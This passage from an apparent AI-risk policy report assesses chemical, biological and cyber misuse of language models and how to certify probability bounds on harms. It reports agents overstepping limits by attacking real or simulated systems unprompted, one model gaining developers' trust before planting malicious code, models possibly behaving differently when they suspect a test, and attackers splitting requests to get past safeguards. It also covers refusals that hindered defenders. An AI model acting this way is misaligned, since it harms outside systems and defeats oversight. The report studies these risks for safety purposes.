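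The case for a probability bound on campaign messages also fails the other tests. Campaigns already have writers, so a single answer from a model adds almost nothing, and the organisers could be anyone from a foreign government to a local party. A model that refused to write persuasive text would be useless to charities, advertisers and candidates. Companies would do better to look for networks of accounts that produce such messages in bulk than to bound the probability of any one message.

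## Chemical and biological weapon instructions

The case for a formal bound is much stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for theft or political persuasion. One attack could kill thousands of people, and few users have an innocent reason to ask for complete instructions. The main doubt is how much a model's answer adds to what an attacker can already do.

### From an answer to mass casualties

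An attacker has to choose an agent, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent and deliver it to the victims. Text can help at every stage, but an attacker can complete only the first with text alone. A model can explain what an attacker needs to acquire, but someone still has to supply it. During production, a model can give a procedure and, unlike a printed manual, help work out what went wrong. It can also explain the principles of delivery, but attackers have little chance to rehearse a release without drawing attention or harming themselves.

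Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each of the last three stages, and so a 1 in 1,000 chance overall. A model that doubles the chance at the production stage raises the overall chance to 2 in 1,000, and one that doubles the chance at all three stages raises it to 8 in 1,000. But if the attacker cannot get the materials at all, better advice on production makes no difference.

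An attacker needs some knowledge that is hard to put into words. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes chemistry as relying on a large amount of this tacit knowledge, including the fine points of a procedure and the ability to foresee problems. A written answer conveys such knowledge poorly, although a model that answers follow-up questions may convey more of it than a book.

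### Toxic chemicals and transmissible pathogens

A toxic chemical harms only the people it reaches, so the death toll depends on how much the attacker makes and how well it spreads. Killing thousands with chemical weapons has taken the resources of a state, as when Iraqi forces attacked the town of Halabja in 1988. A transmissible pathogen multiplies in its victims and passes to others, so even a small release could in principle start a pandemic. Covid-19 has killed at least seven million people by official counts, which indicates the possible scale of a deliberate pandemic but not its likelihood. Biological agents that do not pass between people, such as anthrax, are closer to chemicals because they harm only the people exposed to the release.

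A chemical attacker has to make and handle a large quantity of poison, while a biological attacker needs less material but has to carry out many delicate laboratory steps without contamination. Military programmes of the last century left an extensive public literature on the classic chemical agents. Researchers also publish much about pathogens in order to develop vaccines and treatments, but applying it takes specialised judgement.

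Past attacks often fell short at the production or delivery stage. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and its own plant, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people and injured thousands. The toll could have been far higher if the sect had not rushed production, which left the sarin impure, and released it crudely. Two years earlier, the sect had sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo and apparently made nobody ill, because the strain was harmless. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, whose expertise would have left little need for a language model's help.

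These cases show that money and general scientific training are not enough, but a knowledgeable adviser might have noticed some of the sect's mistakes.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on practical success comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a virus that does not cause disease, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six had only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off.

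Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The Clopper–Pearson intervals for these rates are 1.4 to 12.8 percent and 2.2 to 14.7 percent, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the low rates they observed, they calculate the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

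Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models also reached each of 21 procedural steps, out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success 1.42 times as likely in a typical task (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely in the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35). Both ranges include no benefit, but they make a very large benefit unlikely for these participants and models.

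The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be in a real attack by providing an equipped laboratory and dividing the project into separate tasks. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because both models and people's skill in using them will improve. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025.

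Even a precise ratio would not give $c$, the chance that a harmful answer leads to an extra catastrophe. If a novice would succeed in the whole project with probability $b$ without a model, and the model multiplies this chance by $R$, the added chance is

$$b(R-1).$$

If $b$ is one in a million, a ratio of 1.42 adds about 0.4 in a million, and a ratio of 2.62 adds about 1.6 in a million. Nobody has measured $b$ for a real attack. The ratio also reflects weeks of help from a model, since participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 over the whole trial. One harmful answer would presumably add less.

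### Tests of knowledge, willingness and planning

Models helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63–6.87). On three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, they also beat experts who worked without models.

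The two studies used many of the same models, so the gap between their results probably reflects the tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge and problem-solving on screen, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could make something work with their hands. In the on-screen study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, which is also some evidence about the models' safeguards.

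Other tests measure whether models will answer. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports median attack success rates of 71.3 percent for chemical prompts and 65.7 percent for biological ones across ten models, all now old. Beam, a newer open-weight model from the company Reflection, refused 64.6 percent of 398 high-risk biology requests and answered 97.2 percent of benign ones, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The judges counted any substantive reply as an answer, even if it was wrong, so Beam did not necessarily give useful help on the 35.4 percent of high-risk requests it did not refuse.

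Reflection also tested Beam's knowledge. Beam scored 52 percent on practical virology questions, on which experts had scored 21.1 percent. On the main chemical weapons test, a multiple-choice exam on related knowledge, Beam scored 62.4 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent. Neither score shows whether Beam could guide someone through the work.

In a trial, Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for making a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

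Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial is too weak to establish this. It included no laboratory work and no group that used only the internet. One of the ten Kimi users scored high, so the 95 percent interval for the share of Kimi users who would do so runs from 0.3 to 44.5 percent.

Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for both chemical and biological weapons, which means no material change compared with similar open models. This rating is a poor measure of absolute danger, because if all open models improved together, each could still be rated "Limited" while the danger from all of them grew.

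### What Anthropic has concluded about its models

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It meets the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

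In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 but finds that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that check conversations in real time, and it considers the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible". It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and applied the same protections to it.

The CB-1 label is a precaution and doesn't mean that Anthropic has measured a particular amount of uplift. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise make chemical or biological weapons.

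The CB-2 findings depend heavily on expert judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it points out that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and disclosed no independent check. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, says Anthropic's threat model for these weapons is less formal than its threat model for misaligned AI.

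Anthropic has also begun to publish cases of suspected misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the report includes five cases of possible biological misuse, all involving working scientists, and Anthropic could not establish that they intended harm. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*.

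These users behaved differently from the simulated attackers in published certificates. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence says that people rarely ask for a weapon outright and that the threat comes from gradual, specialised help (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). After being refused, one user turned to less restricted models.

The value of such help may be rising. In another passage quoted by The Western Journal, Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

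### Chemistry and biology on the five tests

C3LLM puts chemical and biological targets in one category, but the two kinds of weapon get different results on the five tests for a useful bound.

| Test | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Loss too large to learn from incidents | Yes | Yes, especially if the agent spreads between people |
| Judge can recognise the harmful answer | Usually for known warfare agents, less often where industrial chemistry overlaps | Usually for complete procedures, often not for help with research |
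| Answer is a substantial part of what the attacker lacks | Doubtful, as much is public and production and delivery are hard | Uncertain and probably rising |
| Testers can model the attacker | Partly | Partly for novices, poorly for scientists |
| Refusal costs little legitimate use | Yes for complete weapon instructions, no for toxicology in general | Yes for complete weapon instructions, no for virology in general |

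In FAR.AI's tests, experts disagreed most about chemistry. The automated judge missed harmful answers most often in biology, so a certificate for biology needs experts to check answers that the judge did not flag.

How much harmless work a model refuses depends on how broadly the developer defines prohibited requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to avoid stopping harmless work, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A vaccine researcher may need many of the same methods as an attacker, but rarely needs a complete plan for making and releasing a weapon.

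### Arguments for and against a bound

Anyone who obtains a working procedure can copy it, so it can spread after a single leak. If ten companies' models each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of leaking the same procedure, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 9.6 percent. Each company therefore needs to keep its own chance of a leak low. Since few users need complete instructions, a developer can aim for a very low rate of such answers without making the model much less useful.

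Sceptics can reply that novices lack the laboratory skill to follow complete instructions and experts can manage without them, so a harmful answer adds little in either case. They can also argue that the money for a certificate would do more good if governments spent it on controlling materials. The laboratory trial gives this objection some support, but it is weaker for people in between, such as a science graduate with access to a laboratory, for whom one missing step could matter. Anthropic wrote its CB-1 threshold with roughly this group in mind.

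Procedures split into harmless-looking questions are a harder problem. Suppose an attacker splits a procedure into six such questions and the model answers each independently with probability 0.9. It will answer all six 53 percent of the time, even if it would give the full procedure only once in a million requests. C3LLM's judge checks whether any single answer reveals the target, so it could label a whole conversation of useful fragments as safe. Attackers can also divide their questions between accounts or companies. But they have to know which questions to ask, so this method favours people who already have some expertise.

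### Which event to certify

A certificate in this area should cover a whole campaign, meaning everything one simulated attacker obtains with a fixed number of prompts, accounts and days. The attacker should have basic technical training and be free to rephrase, split up and repeat requests. Experts would draw up a confidential list of known agents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. For each agent, they would list the production and delivery steps that are essential and hard to learn from public sources.

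The certified event would occur if the campaign's answers, taken together, correctly supply at least one of these steps. This definition includes complete procedures and useful fragments but excludes textbook facts. Chemistry and biology need separate certificates because they differ in the size of the loss and the chance of success.

Such a certificate is feasible. If 300 test campaigns produce no leak, the two-sided 95 percent upper bound on the probability of a leak is 1.2 percent per campaign. Suppose that 20 real attackers a year run similar campaigns, and that society accepts one extra catastrophe in 10,000 years from this source. The bound is then low enough if fewer than about one in 2,400 leaks leads to a catastrophe.

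The estimate for a leak has to allow for copying. If 100 people receive the leaked material and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance per leak is about 1 in 1,000, and the 1.2 percent bound is not tight enough. The developer would need a bound of 0.5 percent, which requires 736 campaigns without a leak. At an hour per campaign, checking them would take an expert about 18 weeks of full-time work. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that a useful test does not need millions of trials when attackers are few and each trial is a long campaign.

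A bound on this event is worth the effort for both chemical and biological weapons. The case is strongest for pathogens that spread between people, because the possible loss is so large that even modest uplift matters. For chemicals, the developer should limit the certificate to known warfare agents and can accept a somewhat higher bound, since an attack would probably kill far fewer people.

### What a low bound would leave uncovered

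A low bound would provide little information about the risk from scientists like those in Anthropic's five cases, who ask for help with research that may be legitimate. It would not cover new weapons either, because experts cannot list the steps for an agent that nobody has designed. Developers still need expert assessments such as the CB-2 determinations to assess the risk of new weapons, and preferably independent ones.

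The bound would also apply to only one configuration of the model, so any certificate for Fable 5 would have lapsed when Anthropic changed its biology blocks. Other ways of accessing a model may have weaker safeguards than the public service. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's biological classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Most of these exchanges were presumably unrelated to weapons, but a certificate for the public service would not have covered any of them.

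## Malicious code and cyberattacks

A weapon procedure causes no harm until someone carries it out, but a model can write a malicious program, run it and break into a network itself. Cyber harm therefore needs three threat models, each of which specifies the event whose probability is bounded and what counts as one trial.

| Threat model | Event to bound | Unit of trial |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes harmful code for a person | The model supplies a working program that could cause a catastrophe | An answer, or a whole conversation |
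| A person directs a model that carries out an attack | The model takes control of a protected system | A task, from first instruction to success or failure |
| A model attacks without being asked | The model attacks a system outside the limits of its task | An hour of operation, or a whole run |

Wang and colleagues computed C3LLM cybercrime bounds only for answers a model gives to a person, but the laws of California and New York mainly cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

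### Why most malicious code is not catastrophic

Most malicious programs do limited damage because they reach few machines. A program that steals passwords works only on computers where the attacker has installed it. If each infection costs the victim $500, the attacker needs two million victims to cause $1 billion in losses. Criminals can also get such programs without a language model. Banks and security companies record enough of the losses for developers to learn from these attacks.

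OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic cyberattack scenarios: self-spreading code that exploits a security flaw in a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

Once released, a self-spreading program needs no further work from the attacker. If the number of infected machines doubles every hour, one infection becomes a million in 20 hours, before most organisations could install a fix. Widely used software adds to the danger because one flaw or one corrupted update can open thousands of networks to attack. The NotPetya attack of 2017 entered through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread by itself and caused damage usually put at about 10 billion dollars. An attack on critical infrastructure can be catastrophic even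 if it hits only one organisation, because people depend on that organisation for power or water.

A certificate for catastrophic code should therefore count only programs that could do one of these things. Running a program on an isolated network shows whether it works and spreads, but someone still has to judge how many real systems have the flaw it exploits.

### Defenders ask for the same things as attackers

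Defenders test their own systems with the same tools attackers use, so they make the same requests, such as asking a model to find a flaw and write an exploit to prove the flaw is real. A judge cannot tell from the answer who owns the target or what the user will do next.

This ambiguity can make a bound on "harmful" answers meaningless. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for working exploits, and 100 of them are criminals, 50 of whom reveal their intentions. If the judge counts only answers to openly malicious requests, a model that refuses those 50 has a harm rate of zero, although it helps the other 50. If the judge counts every working exploit, the developer can get a low rate only by refusing the 99,900 defenders too.

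Such refusals can weaken security. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, the safeguards of leading American models hindered the investigation. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

Testers can give the bound a clear meaning by making every simulated user an attacker who has no permission to access the target. Any substantial help then counts as harmful, however innocent the request sounds. The developer should also report how often the model refuses to help with legitimate security work, because a model that refuses everything would pass the test.

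Companies can block attackers while hindering defenders less by checking who is asking. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. It still expected its safeguards to hinder defenders more than it ultimately intends. Each level of access needs its own certificate. For approved users, the tests should simulate an attacker with a stolen account and an employee who goes beyond the permitted targets, since OpenAI lists both as risks.

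### AISI's simulated networks

The best public evidence on directed attacks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

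A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median time and cost per run for GPT-6.2 Astra were 15.4 hours and 168 dollars (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, December 2026).

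The table shows Clopper–Pearson intervals computed from these counts.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 0.067–0.652 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 0.262–0.878 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0.067–0.652 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 0.067–0.652 |
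| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 0.715–1 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 0.735–1 |

The two results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones don't prove that the newer version is better. Two models that each had a 45 percent chance of success per run would differ by three or more successes in ten runs each about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower provides stronger evidence of improvement, because the newer version solved it and the first version could not.

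Each interval applies to one model on one network. To bound the success rate on company networks in general, AISI would have to draw a new network for every run from a large and varied collection.

The networks also differ from real ones. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, and AISI had turned off some of the protections built into Windows. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real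 ones.

These differences make the ranges easier than many real targets, but a human attacker who steered the model or spent more on it could do better than the model did alone. The intervals are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on success against a real company.

### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach that level.

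Part of the evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a working attack in 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

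The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI for cyber risk, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also notes that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that no successful attack on a fully hardened target was observed. Astra failed all seven challenges in the hardest group, but even if those seven were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 41 percent.

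A designation of this kind needs no probability, because a few successes are enough to show that a model has a capability.

### Capability, willingness and deployed safeguards

AISI's ranges measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to, and on Zero Energy the testers had also disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI replied that the released GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter protections than the version AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Twelve successes in 12 runs therefore do not mean that a criminal with an ordinary account would succeed.

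Refusal tests measure a model's willingness to help with cyberattacks. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI used automated attackers to write a fixed set of prompts that could defeat earlier models, and it tested both models without the product's filters. Astra's attack success rate of 8.5 percent applies only to that set, so it gives no bound for other prompts.

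To measure behaviour under deployed safeguards, testers would have to let simulated criminals attempt whole attacks through the released product, with its filters, monitoring and account bans in place. No one appears to have published a rate measured this way for a 2026 model.

Multiplying capability by willingness would not give that rate, because an attack has many steps and the attacker can retry them. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the safeguards block each one 10 percent of the time, independently. An attacker who gives up at the first block gets through 3.4 percent of the time ($0.9^{32}$). An attacker who can retry each blocked step once gets through 72 percent of the time ($0.99^{32}$). A safeguard that links the attempts and closes the account would prevent many of these retries, but testing single answers would not show that effect.

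OpenAI assesses cyber risk at the level of operations and campaigns because users can split an attack into steps that are each permissible. A low bound on the probability of a harmful answer therefore doesn't imply a low bound on the probability of a completed attack.

### Attacks that nobody requested

A model can also attack a system because doing so helps it finish a task. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents in security tests attacked real organisations more than once in July 2026, and that in AISI's own case this happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had already found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions in its cyber evaluations. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

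AISI later built a simulation to measure one serious form of this behaviour, a supply-chain attack, in which the model plants malicious code in software that others use. The simulation gave models a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the outside world's responses, so no real system was at risk.

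GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity. The article does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot compute confidence intervals for these rates.

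OpenAI's system card gives counts for what appears to be an earlier round of the same evaluation. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12.0 percent (95 percent interval 9.3–15.2). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra attacked in 2 of 500, or 0.4 percent (0.05–1.4). Clear limits evidently make attacks much rarer and the event easier to judge. In some runs Astra asked for permission, received an automated reply and went ahead, so the judge's rule has to state what counts as permission.

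In another evaluation, the same two models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard exercises with a vulnerable system nearby that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into that system in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. The rate of unrequested attacks depends on the tasks, the instructions and the available targets, so a model has no single rate.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the measured rates overstate the danger. But in past incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they attacked, so a model's restraint toward systems it believes are real offers little protection.

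### Bounds per task and per hour

For unrequested attacks, the most relevant distribution is the model's ordinary work. OpenAI approximated it with 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063 percent, interval 0.043–0.088) as seriously misaligned, for actions such as deleting data without approval or getting around security controls. It flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns (0.135 percent, interval 0.106–0.169).

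The monitor flagged no turn from either model as part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent draws, the upper bound on the rate of such flags would be about 1 in 14,700, which allows up to about 68 flags a day at a million tasks a day. The bound doesn't cover plans that the monitor missed. It also doesn't cover behaviour that develops over several turns, because OpenAI sampled only the last turn.

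Agents that run continuously have no natural number of tasks, so a rate per hour is more useful. Suppose that attacks occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and after $T$ hours without an attack the two-sided 95 percent upper bound is

$$\overline{\lambda}=\frac{\ln 40}{T}\approx\frac{3.7}{T}.$$

After 10,000 hours without an attack, the developer can claim an attack rate of at most one per 2,700 hours. If it then runs 100,000 agents at once, that bound allows up to 37 attacks per hour.

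Hours within one run are rarely independent. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes earned developers' trust with legitimate contributions before submitting malicious code, so the first hours of an attack looked harmless. Agents that exchange messages can also start attacking together. In these cases the tester should count a whole run, or a whole group of agents, as one trial.

### Cyber harms on the five tests

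The five tests for a useful bound give a different result for each threat model.

| Test | Code for a person | Directed attack | Unrequested attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss too large to learn from incidents | Rarely, except for self-spreading programs and attacks on widely used software or infrastructure | Yes for critical targets | Possibly, though incidents so far have been limited |
| Judge can recognise the event | Can tell whether code works, often not whether its use is harmful | Yes, by checking who controls the simulated system | Usually, if the limits of the task are explicit |
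| Model supplies a substantial part of what the attacker lacks | No for common programs, yes for exploits of unknown flaws | Yes, as the model does most of the work | Yes, as there is no human attacker |
| Testers can model the behaviour | Partly | Partly, as networks and defenders vary | Partly, as models may recognise a test |
| Refusal costs little legitimate use | No | No, unless users can prove permission | Yes, as hardly anyone wants such attacks |

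### Arguments for and against certification

Attempted cyberattacks are frequent and cheap, which strengthens the case for a formal probability bound. Someone with 10,000 dollars could pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. If each run independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 95 percent.

Testing is cheap because a program can check whether the model has taken control, without an expert to grade its answer. A bound of one in a thousand requires 3,688 runs in which the model never takes control. At 168 dollars a run, these would cost about 620,000 dollars, which a large developer can afford. Runs that safeguards stop early would cost less.

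The main objection to certifying this risk is that capabilities change too fast. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that no model had crossed its early-warning line for cyber offence. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

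Fast progress can also lower the tolerable probability that a request gets past a model's safeguards. When a new model can do more with each such request, each success is more likely to lead to catastrophe. A bound that was low enough for one model may therefore be too high for its successor, even if the successor refuses just as often.

Attackers can also switch to models without enforceable safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger advances of spring 2026. If open models do match them, a tight bound on a closed model prevents extra harm for only a few months. Those months still matter if defenders use them to find and fix flaws.

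### Which cyber events to certify

Ordinary malicious code does not justify a formal probability bound, because each incident causes limited losses and refusing requests for it hinders defenders. An attack success rate and a count of reported misuse are enough, as they are for theft.

A probability bound is worth having for directed attacks on critical targets. As with chemical and biological weapons, each trial should be a whole campaign. For cyberattacks, the campaign should be run through the released product with all its safeguards. The certified event is that the attacker takes control of a simulated power, water or financial network, or produces a working self-spreading exploit for widely used software. This definition covers the few kinds of code that could be catastrophic. Testers should sample from many networks, include active defenders and repeat the test for every major model.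 If the event occurs in none of 300 campaigns, the bound is 1.2 percent, which may be far too high if thousands of criminals try.

Attacks that a model carries out without being asked are the best suited to certification. They are easy to identify when the task has explicit limits, and preventing them takes away almost nothing users want. The developer can sample tasks from its own records and run as many as its budget allows. The certificate should count completed attacks on outside systems separately from minor oversteps, which are far more common and would otherwise account for most of the measured rate. Since a model may behave better when it detects a test, the developer should also record how many hours its agents run in real use and how many attacks its monitors find there.
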